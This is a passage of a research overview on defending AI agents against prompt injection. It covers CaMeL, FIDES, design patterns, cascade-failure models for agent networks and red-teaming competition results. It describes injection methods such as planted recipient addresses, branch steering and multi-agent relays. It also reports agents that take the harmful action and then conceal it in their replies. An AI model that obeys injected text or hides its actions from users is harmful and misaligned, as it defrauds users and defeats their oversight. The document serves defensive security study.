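Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard, so each of their six design patterns makes the agent less flexible.

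| Pattern | How it works | What an injection cannot do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Reach the model through those results | A misleading request can select the wrong action |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | Add a tool call | Change the content of a planned email |
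| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Affect how the agent treats other documents | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text and stores its answer out of the planner's sight | Give the planner instructions | Put a false value in the stored answer |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Add a step to the program | Change the values the program handles |
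| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Shape the reply through a malicious request | Influence the action taken before the deletion |

These guarantees depend on ordinary software enforcing the separation. In the map-reduce pattern, for example, a program has to reject any answer other than yes or no, because a free-text answer could pass the injection to the next step.

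How much usefulness an agent loses under these designs depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find that an assistant that searches a user's files would lose most of the benefit of a language model if it were built as an action selector. They expect an email assistant to lose little by planning first, because the content of an email should seldom decide which actions to take. The travel refund is an exception, because an approval in the email should determine what happens next.

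### CaMeL, step by step

Design patterns in which the agent plans first still let an attacker change the values in the plan. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti and others, presents CaMeL, which adds a check on those values. Willison, who proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023, explains CaMeL with an example from the paper. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker could plant text in the notes that makes the agent mistake the attacker's address for Bob's.

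First, a planning model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it. The text planted in the notes therefore cannot add a step.

An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program. When it reaches the notes, it passes them to a second model that has no tools and must return text in the format of an email address. The planted text causes this model to return the attacker's address. In a plain dual LLM design, the attack would succeed because the agent would carry out the correct plan with the attacker as the recipient.

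CaMeL's interpreter also tracks where every value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tag, one recording a value's sources and the other listing who may read it. The address carries a tag showing that it came from the notes, and anything computed from the address inherits that tag. The document carries a list of permitted readers.

Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that checks the tags and then allows or refuses the action. A suitable policy here would allow a document to be sent only to people who already have permission to read it. The attacker has no such permission, so the interpreter refuses to send the document or asks the user first, without needing to identify the planted text as an attack.

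This protection blocks only what the policy forbids. If the attacker had substituted the address of a colleague who may read the document, the email would go to the wrong person. The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is genuine, that every source is tagged correctly, and that the interpreter has no bugs. According to Willison, CaMeL's designers acknowledge that writing and maintaining the policies is a burden on users. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends generating least-privilege policies in a way that software can verify, but treats this as an open research problem.

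Microsoft's FIDES, presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also labels data and enforces fixed policies, but its planner chooses one step at a time. Ordinarily, once such a planner read an untrusted email, its whole conversation would be treated as untrusted, and the policy would then forbid any consequential action. FIDES avoids this by keeping the email in a variable the planner cannot see. A second model can extract an answer from the email in a restricted format.

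### What the guarantees cost in completed tasks

Most of the measurements use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which testers plant injections in 97 ordinary tasks across office work, messaging, banking and travel. Separate studies have measured the two ways CaMeL fails tasks.

One loss comes from planning before seeing the data. If the right next step depends on what an email or database contains, a program written in advance may not include it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this loss by running CaMeL without any policies on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that needed several agents. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem to anticipate more when they write plans.

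The policies cause the other loss. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. Without policies, it completed 67% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. With policies, it completed 37.5% with each model and blocked the attack in every attacked run that finished. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are about 25 points either way, but a fall this large on both models is unlikely to be chance. Some tasks require an action that a policy forbids, such as paying a bill whose details are in an untrusted file. A deployed system could ask the user instead of refusing, which would let it complete some of them but bring back the problem of approval fatigue.

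*SecureClaw* (2026) reports an even lower task completion rate for an adapted version of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing design that keeps the usual loop of acting and observing, completed 59. Adapting a rival's software can lower its score, so this result probably understates CaMeL's performance. CaMeL is also more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median task it used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

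With its policies on, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo and completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, or 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, FIDES still hid untrusted text from the planner, but some attacks succeeded and it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner.

### Leaks, and a case that tracking cannot settle

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. When a program skips a step because of a secret value, the skip reveals something about the secret, but the interpreter does not always tag the affected data. The code that retries a failed plan, which is outside the tracked part of the system, also leaks information. Each refusal can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

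An alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value carries a label. A proof checked in Lean shows that untrusted or secret inputs can influence protected results only through whether the program finishes. Programmers can make exceptions, called endorsements, but must write them explicitly so that a reviewer can find them. An agent built in LLMbda tests its plan in a simulated bank before it touches real data. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking runs, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

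Both successful attacks involved the same task. The user had told the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsements, both the attack and the legitimate version of the task fail. The CaMeL paper had already described this case and excluded it from the attacks the system was meant to stop. The case illustrates Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof, because the user has left the decision to a file, and a forged file can look the same as a genuine one. Only outside evidence, such as a purchase order, could show which is genuine.

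Another weakness of CaMeL is that it checks one action at a time. An extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole plan before anything runs, against rules such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". If the plan breaks a rule, the software shows the planner a sequence of steps that would violate it, and the planner tries again. But the check simplifies loops, so it also rejects some safe plans.

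### Agents that click, and agents that talk to each other

CaMeL's policies work because a tool such as "send email" has a clear meaning. An agent that operates a computer through its screen mostly clicks, and a click can open a menu or delete a file. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write out branches for everything the screen might show. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 in AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the defence. An attacker still could not add steps to the plan, but could use a fake button to steer the agent into a harmful branch already in it, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Cross-checking the screen against the page's underlying code and against a second model only lowers the odds of an attack.

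The guarantee can also disappear when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An injection in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as harmless data. The coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though no agent had broken its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system with more than one agent and one untrusted source has this weakness.

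The remedy splits each message into instructions, which must not depend on anything a tool returned, and data, which the receiving agent's planner cannot see. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with split messages. On the maintenance tasks, splitting the messages reduced completed work by a further 3.2 percentage points. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because GPT-5.5 also scored zero with no defence, which suggests that the benchmark's attacks are too weak to test the newest models. The proof that the remedy works is better evidence, although the current software inherits some of CaMeL's tracking gaps.

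That proof covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each takes orders from a single parent. The furniture maker's agent and the timber merchant's agent are not arranged like this. They belong to different companies, and neither company can check how the other labels its data.

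## Mathematical models of how failures spread

The furniture maker cannot inspect the timber merchant's agent, so it has to plan for that agent's failure. How far the damage spreads depends on the links between agents and what they have in common. Epidemiologists, power engineers and nuclear safety analysts worked on this problem long before AI agents existed, and five of their models cover most of it. Branching, epidemic and interdependent-network models describe contagion, Motter and Lai's model describes load redistribution, and the beta-factor model describes common-cause failure.

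### Branching

In a branching model, each failure causes a random number of further failures, with an average of *R*. One initial failure leads to *R* failures in the next round, *R*² in the round after that, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

Suppose four other agents read each of the invoice agent's approvals, and a false approval has a 20% chance of causing each of them to make a wrong decision. If four more agents read each of those decisions with the same chance of error, and so on, *R* is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. One false approval then leads to an average of 5 wrong decisions, including the approval itself. If the chance of error rises to just under 24%, *R* is 0.95 and the average total is 20, four times as many. Adding a fifth reader at each step while keeping the chance at 20% would bring *R* to 1, and the average total would have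 no limit.

When *R* is above 1, a cascade can keep growing until it runs out of components to damage, but it can also die out early by chance. If *R* is 2 and failures occur independently, about 20% of cascades stop while they are still small. A company could therefore survive an incident or two and wrongly conclude that its system is safe.

In a branching model, *R* is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Epidemiologists call it the reproduction number, and researchers also use branching models for blackouts. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies power grids with a model in which *R* is exactly 1. At that value, most cascades are small and a few are enormous. The probability of a cascade of a given size is inversely proportional to that size raised to the power 3/2, so a cascade 100 times larger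 is only 1,000 times less likely.

The formula assumes that each failure reaches components that have not already failed. This is roughly true in a sparse network with few short loops, and Brummitt and colleagues found that the approximation matched their simulations on maps of two real grids. The formula would overstate the damage in an office where four agents all read each other's work, because it would count the same agent's failure more than once.

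### Epidemics on networks

Unlike branching models, epidemic models include a map of which components are connected, and they allow for repair. An infected component infects each neighbour at rate β and recovers at rate δ, after which it can catch the infection again. Researchers use these models for diseases and computer viruses, and the models would also suit a malicious instruction that agents copy into each other's memories until somebody deletes it.

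The map takes the form of a matrix *A*, a table with a row and a column for every component. An entry *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if components *i* and *j* have a link and 0 if they do not. *Epidemic Spread in Human Networks* (2011) gives the rate at which component *i*'s probability of infection, *p*ᵢ, changes over time:

d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = β(1 − *p*ᵢ) Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ − δ*p*ᵢ

The first term is new infections from neighbours and the second is recoveries. Early in an outbreak hardly anything is infected, so 1 − *p*ᵢ is close to 1 and the formula becomes a simple multiplication by the matrix. The fastest-growing pattern of infection then changes at the rate βλ₁ − δ, where λ₁ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the matrix multiplies that pattern. The outbreak dies out if

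β/δ < 1/λ₁

The right-hand side is the epidemic threshold. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) defines it as the value below which an epidemic shrinks exponentially and above which it persists and can break out across the network. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) credits the result to a 2003 paper by Wang, Chakrabarti and others.

A ring and a hub show how much the arrangement of links affects the threshold. In a ring, every component has two neighbours. If each component has the value 1, its neighbours' values add up to 2, so λ₁ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. In a hub with 100 spokes, suppose the hub has the value 10 and each spoke has the value 1. The hub's neighbours add up to 100, and each spoke's only neighbour has the value 10. Both sums are ten times the component's own value, so λ₁ is 10 and the threshold is 0.1. A ring of 101 components has one more link than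 this hub and its spokes, but an infection must be five times as strong to persist in the ring.

Suppose staff clean an infected agent after one day on average, and an infected agent passes the malicious instruction along each link once every five days. The ratio of the infection rate to the cleaning rate, β/δ, is then 0.2, so the infection dies out in the ring but can persist around the hub. To get below the threshold, the company would have to clean its agents more than twice as fast or reduce the hub to fewer than 25 spokes.

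The threshold is approximate because the formula treats neighbours' infections as independent. But an infected component's neighbours are more likely than other components to be infected already, which leaves fewer of them to infect. The formula therefore overestimates the spread, and the true threshold for a long ring is well above 0.5. A ratio below 1/λ₁ is good evidence that an outbreak will die out, but a ratio above it is weaker evidence that one will last.

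*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extends this result to a wide class of disease models and to any network whose links work in both directions. But links between agents often work in only one direction. For example, a forecasting agent may read the invoice agent's approvals without writing back.

*Effect of the Interconnected Network Structure on the Epidemic Threshold* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2013) derives the ratio of infection rate to recovery rate above which an infection can persist in two connected networks. This threshold is 1/λ₁(*A* + α*B*), where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, *A* holds the links inside each network, *B* holds the links between them, and α is the infection rate across links between the networks divided by the rate across links inside them. If two companies each run a ring of agents, and each agent also has an equally infectious link to its counterpart in the other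 company, every agent has three neighbours instead of two and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.33. An infection with a ratio of 0.4 would die out in either company alone but could persist in the connected pair, and neither company would discover this by testing only its own network.

Hubs also matter when agents influence each other's opinions, which is a different process. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. Overturning a shared convention took 3% of agents when they were placed at hubs and 16% when they were placed at random.

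### Overload

To model load redistribution, Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, give each component *j* a capacity in proportion to its normal load *L*ⱼ:

*C*ⱼ = (1 + α)*L*ⱼ

Here α is the spare capacity as a share of the normal load. When a component fails, its load moves to other components. Any component whose new load exceeds its capacity also fails, and its load moves in turn.

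The arithmetic is easiest if the survivors share the load equally, as the ten invoice-processing services did. Ten servers running at 80% of capacity (α = 0.25) can survive two losses, which put the remaining eight at exactly 100%. A third loss puts the last seven at 114%, and they all fail. In general, *n* servers running at a share *u* of capacity can survive up to *n*(1 − *u*) losses. The remaining servers keep working until that limit is passed, so surviving one or two losses is little evidence that the system will survive another.

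Dividing a failed line's load equally among the remaining lines is a simplification, but *Attack vulnerability of power systems under an equal load redistribution model* (2018) concludes that it captures the general behaviour of power systems well. In that model, the most damaging lines to attack are those with the highest product of load and spare capacity. Losing one of them adds load to the remaining lines and removes some of the spare capacity that could have absorbed it.

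Motter and Lai's own version follows the network's layout more closely. Every pair of components exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path, and a component's load is the number of shortest paths that run through it. In a simulated network of about 5,000 components with a few large hubs, random single failures did little harm. But with 20% spare capacity, removing one of the most heavily loaded components shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even 100% spare capacity, which few companies would pay for, did not prevent the loss of over 20% of the network. A network in which every component had exactly three links had no cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity.

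They found the same weakness in maps of real systems. On a map of the western US power grid, removing one heavily loaded component cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even with 100% spare capacity. Removing the components with the most links did not set off a large cascade, so protecting only those components would have left the grid vulnerable.

Overloads can also appear far from the original failure, as in the simulated cascade of line failures on the British transmission grid described in *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015). An operator who watches only the neighbours of a failed component could therefore miss the next failure. According to *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), later work has shown that a network can collapse suddenly when enough components fail at random.

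### Networks that depend on each other

A power station needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other in this way. Each component has one partner in the other network, and each partner needs the other to work. A component works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network.

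Suppose some power stations fail. The computers that depend on them also fail, which cuts other computers off from their main cluster. The disconnected computers stop working, so the stations they control stop too, which breaks up the power network further. The process repeats until both networks stabilize or collapse.

For networks with random links and an average of *k* links per component, the share of components that must survive the initial loss is

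1/*k* for a single network, and 2.4554/*k* for a dependent pair

If components have an average of 4 links each, a single network fragments when random failures remove 75% of them. A pair of networks that depend on each other collapses after a loss of about 39%. A single network that lost 39% would still have around 54% of its original components working together.

The pair also fails more abruptly than a single network. A single network's main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing as losses approach 75%. In the dependent pair, about 31% of components are still working together just before the critical point, and just past it no large working cluster remains. An operator monitoring the size of the working cluster would have little warning of the collapse.

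Hubs, the components with the most connections, help a single network survive random failures, because such failures seldom hit a hub and the hubs hold the rest together. In this model of two dependent networks, however, a hub may rely on a poorly connected partner that is easily cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues found that dependent networks were therefore more fragile when the number of connections varied more widely between components.

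Researchers use the model to study infrastructure such as electricity and communications, and its assumptions are deliberately harsh. Every component depends on exactly one partner, chosen at random, and has no battery, second supplier or manual control to fall back on. Real systems usually have some of these, so the 39% figure is more useful as evidence that mutual dependence is dangerous than as an estimate of when a particular system would fail.

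### Common-cause failure

All the models so far require a link for the failure to travel along, but common-cause failure does not. In a lecture on dependent failures, Zio (2025) contrasts the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, a common cause, with the 2003 North American blackout, in which failures added load to the remaining components. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that a shared cause can cancel the benefit of redundancy, and they trace formal guidance on modelling such failures to a 1975 nuclear safety study.

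The beta-factor model is the simplest method. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a shared cause that disables the whole group. (This β has nothing to do with the infection rate.) If each component fails with probability *Q*, the chance that all *n* fail together is approximately

β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)ⁿ

If five backup pumps each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, the probability that all five fail together is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables all five, the probability is about 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in a thousand, which is ten million times higher. The chance of all five failing separately is too small to affect this result.

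Buying more pumps barely reduces the risk. Two pumps would fail together with a probability of about 0.00108, so the other three reduce the risk by only 7%. Making the pumps less alike, which lowers β, would reduce it much more. The same reasoning applies to a company that uses five agents to check each invoice but runs them all on one model.

The answer depends heavily on β, which is hard to measure. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) uses a range of 2% to 20% for nuclear systems, so the example's value of one tenth is reasonable for a nuclear plant. For digital controls, *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) has analysts grade eight aspects of a system and converts the grades into a value for β. This makes the analysts' judgements consistent, but the result still depends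 on those judgements. The worst grades throughout give a β of 0.3 and the best give 0.001. In the pump example, that range would put the chance of losing all five pumps anywhere between 1 in 333 and 1 in 100,000.

The beta-factor model also assumes that a common cause always disables every component in the group, which is why PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, calls it the most basic model. In practice, a faulty update might disable only three pumps out of five. The alpha-factor model estimates separately how often two, three or more components fail together. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause*, describe it as one of the most widely adopted alternatives, supported by a database and software from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Even with those records, the NRC cautions that uncertainties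 can lead analysts to overestimate the risk of common-cause failure.

### Why a map of links is not enough

Several of these models predict damage from the pattern of connections. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested whether that pattern predicts blackouts well. They took 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America and removed up to ten stations at a time, at random or by targeting important ones. For each case, they used only a map of the connections to calculate how many generators the remaining stations could still reach. They then simulated the resulting blackout, including the flow of current and the automatic disconnection of overloaded lines.

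The correlation between lost connections and blackout size was 0.477, so lost connections accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. Many cases with under 10% of connections lost still produced very large blackouts. This happens because electricity divides among all available routes according to the resistance of each, so the extra current from a failure may appear somewhere other than the nearest stations. In many simple models, a failed station's load moves to its nearest neighbours instead.

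Errors like this can mislead people deciding what to protect. A 2009 paper by Wang and Rong, which attracted attention from the press and the government, used a map-based model to argue that attacks on lightly loaded stations could cause disproportionate damage. Hines and colleagues found that losing ten of the least-used stations blacked out 5% of demand on average, compared with 72% for the ten busiest and 20% for ten chosen at random. They measured load differently from Wang and Rong, so this is not an exact test of the earlier result.

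The maps still correctly showed that targeted attacks generally do more harm than random failures. Hines and colleagues also simulated their blackouts, so they were comparing two kinds of model rather than checking the maps against real blackouts. But their simulation is the better guide because it included the physics that the maps left out.

How failures spread between agents depends on what each agent does with a message, just as how they spread through physical infrastructure depends on physics. A map of the connections can show that a forecasting agent reads an invoice agent's approvals, but not whether it checks them, how much money depends on the forecast, or how quickly anyone would notice a mistake.

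### When more connections help

Brummitt and colleagues used a model in which links carry load and found that connections have mixed effects, whereas they appear purely harmful in the interdependent-network model. Grains of sand, which represent load, fall at random on the components of a network. A component with too much sand topples and passes one grain to each neighbour, which may topple in turn.

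One study joined two simulated networks of 2,000 components each and varied the share of components that had a link to the other network. As this share rose from almost nothing to about 7.5%, the chance that a cascade would cover more than half of a given network fell by about 70%. Beyond that point, the chance rose again.

The branching formula helps explain the benefit. In an isolated network, each toppling causes one more on average, so *R* is 1 and the expected number of topplings has no limit. When 7.5% of components are connected to the other network, some sand leaves and *R* within the first network falls to about 0.981. The expected number of topplings is then about 53, not counting the effect of any sand that comes back. With too many connections, a lot of sand comes back, and the neighbour's cascades spread into the first network more easily.

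Adding links between networks may benefit one network but harm the system as a whole. In the sandpile model used by Brummitt and colleagues, each new link let the components hold more sand, and the largest cascades across the two networks together grew as connections increased. This growth mostly disappeared when they moved existing links instead of adding new ones, so the extra load was its main cause. Small cascades also became more common with more connections, even while large ones became rarer.

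The operators of two connected networks may not agree on how many links to build between them. When one network had more capacity than the other, the lower-capacity network suffered larger cascades spreading from the other. It did best with about 5% of components connected, while the higher-capacity network did best with about 30%. Brummitt and colleagues suggest that this could lead to an arms race for capacity.

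The sandpile model does not follow the laws of electricity, so the 7.5% is not a target for grid owners. It is useful to distinguish links that offer spare capacity, such as a connection to a second invoice service that can take over some of the work, from links that create a dependency, such as an agent's need for another company's approval before it can act.

### Thresholds and shared shocks in agent populations

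The monograph *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 22 August 2026) applies several of these ideas to large populations of AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, writing in a personal capacity. They prove their results from stated assumptions and confirm many of the formulas by simulation, but the simulations do not test whether real agents behave as modeled. They say that all their numbers are illustrative.

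| Result they derive | Inputs they assume |
|---|---|
| A larger population does not dilute a shared shock | How often the shock occurs, and how much harm it does |
| A compromise can reach a large share of agents once *R* exceeds 1 | Random links, with the same independent chance of transmission on each |
| Dividing the population into *m* segments cuts the largest outbreak to 1/*m* of its size | The attack starts in one place, and agents keep as many links as before |
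| Persuasion between agents can push a safe network over the threshold | A persuaded agent spreads the compromise as well as a hacked one does |
| Agents can fail together without sharing a model | Agents rely on each other more under stress |
| Detection cannot reduce irreversible harm | Detection acts only after the harmful action |

Their result on shared shocks is close to a financial version of the beta-factor model. Suppose a faulty model update does 1 unit of harm to each agent and occurs in 3% of periods, while unrelated errors average 0.15 units per agent. Financial supervisors often look at the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The update occurs in three-fifths of those cases, so in a very large population their average harm per agent is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 units, compared with 0.18 across all periods. Without the shared update, the average for the worst cases would fall towards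 0.15 as the population grew.

This is the basis for the paper's main policy conclusion, that supervisors should limit dependence on any single AI model before trouble occurs. The argument is qualitatively sound, but its strength depends on how often such a shock occurs, which nobody knows. If the update failed in 0.3% of periods, its contribution would be 0.06 units instead of 0.6.

For contagion, they place agents in a random network. Each agent has *c* links on average, and a compromise crosses each link with probability *q*, so *R* = *cq*. Above the threshold of 1, a large outbreak reaches a share *S* of the population, where

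*S* = 1 − e^(−*RS*)

This share is 31% at an *R* of 1.2, 64% at 1.6 and 80% at 2. Random networks have few large hubs, which can lower the threshold a great deal, as in the example of the hub with 100 spokes. Real agent networks may well have large hubs, for example where many agents report to one coordinator. Nagaraj and Lee accept that the exact threshold would change with the shape of the network.

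The estimates of what segmentation achieves differ between chapters because the assumptions differ. In one chapter, agents keep the same number of links after the split, all within their own segment. With an *R* of 2 and four segments, an outbreak that starts in one segment still sweeps through it and reaches 20% of the whole population. An attacker who can start in all four segments at once still reaches 80%. In the next chapter, the links between segments are removed and not replaced, so four segments would reduce *R* from 2 to 0.5 and the outbreak would die out. A company that divides its agents therefore needs to know whether cut-off agents will find new partners inside their segment. If they do, segmentation limits the damage but does not stop the spread.

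A hijacked agent might also spread harm by persuasion, such as by convincing another agent to make a payment, without exploiting a technical flaw. If each agent can address *c*′ others and persuades each with probability *p*, Nagaraj and Lee add the two routes, so *R* = *cq* + *c*′*p*. A network with a technical *R* of 0.8 looks safe, but adding 0.4 from persuasion raises the total to 1.2 and makes a large outbreak possible. This assumes that an agent tricked into acting can then spread the compromise by both routes. If it could pass on only the persuasion, *R* would be the larger of the two numbers, 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the first assumption is usually right where agents write to shared files, which seems plausible, and recommend it to supervisors as the cautious choice.

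Agents that copy each other amplify any shock they share. If each agent copies half of its peers' average behaviour, the effect of the shock doubles, by the same 1/(1 − *x*) formula as in branching. Constant copying cannot create a shared shock, but if agents copy more under stress, they all become more harmful at the same moment, even if each runs on a different model. Nagaraj and Lee call this increase in copying under stress a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed the crowd less than human professionals had, but nobody has yet repeated it under stressful conditions.

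Their claim about irreversible harm is true almost by definition, because they assume that detection comes too late. It is not an argument against the human approval that the official guidance recommends, because they class mandatory sign-off before an action as prevention.

Measurement is the largest gap. A population of agents may have had one system-wide failure or none, too few to estimate how often such failures occur. Total losses also look much the same whether agents failed because they share a model, infected each other or copied each other, although each cause needs a different remedy. More data on total losses would not show which cause was responsible. Nagaraj and Lee suggest deliberately varying which agents may contact each other and checking whether failures still occur together.

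## Attack tests on single agents

Nagaraj and Lee's formulas depend on *q*, the chance that a compromise spreads from one agent to another, but nobody has measured it for real networks. The nearest measurements come from red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system with its developer's permission to find its weaknesses. Most red-teaming targets one agent at a time and produces an attack success rate. An agent's rate can vary widely with what the attackers know, how many attempts they get and what counts as a success.

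### Why fixed lists of attacks mislead

The simplest test runs a list of known attacks against an agent and counts how many work. The results go out of date quickly, because developers can train a model or tune a filter on the listed attacks, and attackers can write new ones.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and others, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules). The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr's team adapted its attacks to each defence and pushed most of the rates above 90%. The original tests had used old attacks, so they gave little indication of how hard the defences were to beat. The email assistant that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested also became far easier to hijack once a second model could revise the attacks. Real attackers can revise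 their attacks too, so a test is informative only if it allows this.

Public competitions can provide fresh attacks. A 2025 competition described by Zou and others drew 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The benchmark built from the competition soon became too easy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 no longer includes the benchmark, because Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases.

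### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that develops tools for attacking AI systems, then ran a competition on prompt injection alone. Its partners included the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%).

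In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary job and the attacker could insert text in one place. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools, for example in online shopping or healthcare. In 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email and must get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The harmful action always resembled the agent's job, so a filter that looked only for unrelated actions would probably have missed it.

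Most scenarios used two checks. Ordinary software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, one of which was always whether the reply concealed the injection and the action. The attack had to score above 7 on every criterion. Seven scenarios used only the software check, and two used only the language model.

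Concealment matters because a user who notices nothing wrong will not cancel the payment or restore the file. But counting only concealed attacks makes the agents look safer than they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second judge in about 53% of those cases, for an overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, 0.5%, but only 24% of its harmful actions passed the second judge, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. For actions that nobody can reverse, the rates of harmful action are the better guide, because a fraudulent payment has still been made even if the agent openly reports it.

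The rates also depend on what the organisers counted as an attempt. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted only 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of these succeeded. The unsubmitted attempts were mostly drafts and failures, which lower the overall rate.

Attacks succeeded most often against tool-using agents (4.8%), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding agents resisted attacks better partly because the organisers built those scenarios from real work sessions, which resemble the models' safety training. If so, the artificial scenarios overstate the danger somewhat.

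Attacks succeeded at least sometimes against every model, including Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a difficult science test, but the attack success rate was 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% for Kimi K2. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than general ability.

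### Attacks that work on several models

To see whether attacks that work on one model also work on others, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 models and two more. Of these attacks, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. These rates are higher than those in the competition because every rerun attack had already worked at least once.

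Attacks that beat a strong model usually worked on weaker ones, but seldom the other way round. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker therefore gains little against the strongest models by practising on a weak one that anyone can download. The sample of 44 is small, though, and the transfer rates may be inflated because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another.

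One attack template worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios with only slight changes in wording. A single participant wrote all 63 successful versions. A company that bought agents from several suppliers would have had only limited protection against this template.

### What the attackers knew

The participants had advantages that most criminals lack. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of the injection, knew exactly which action to aim for, and could retry without anyone blocking them. A thief who emails the furniture maker would know little of this and would risk discovery with each failed attempt. The organisers also asked suppliers to turn off their filters, and most of the models ran without extended thinking, the step-by-step reasoning that a model can write before it answers.

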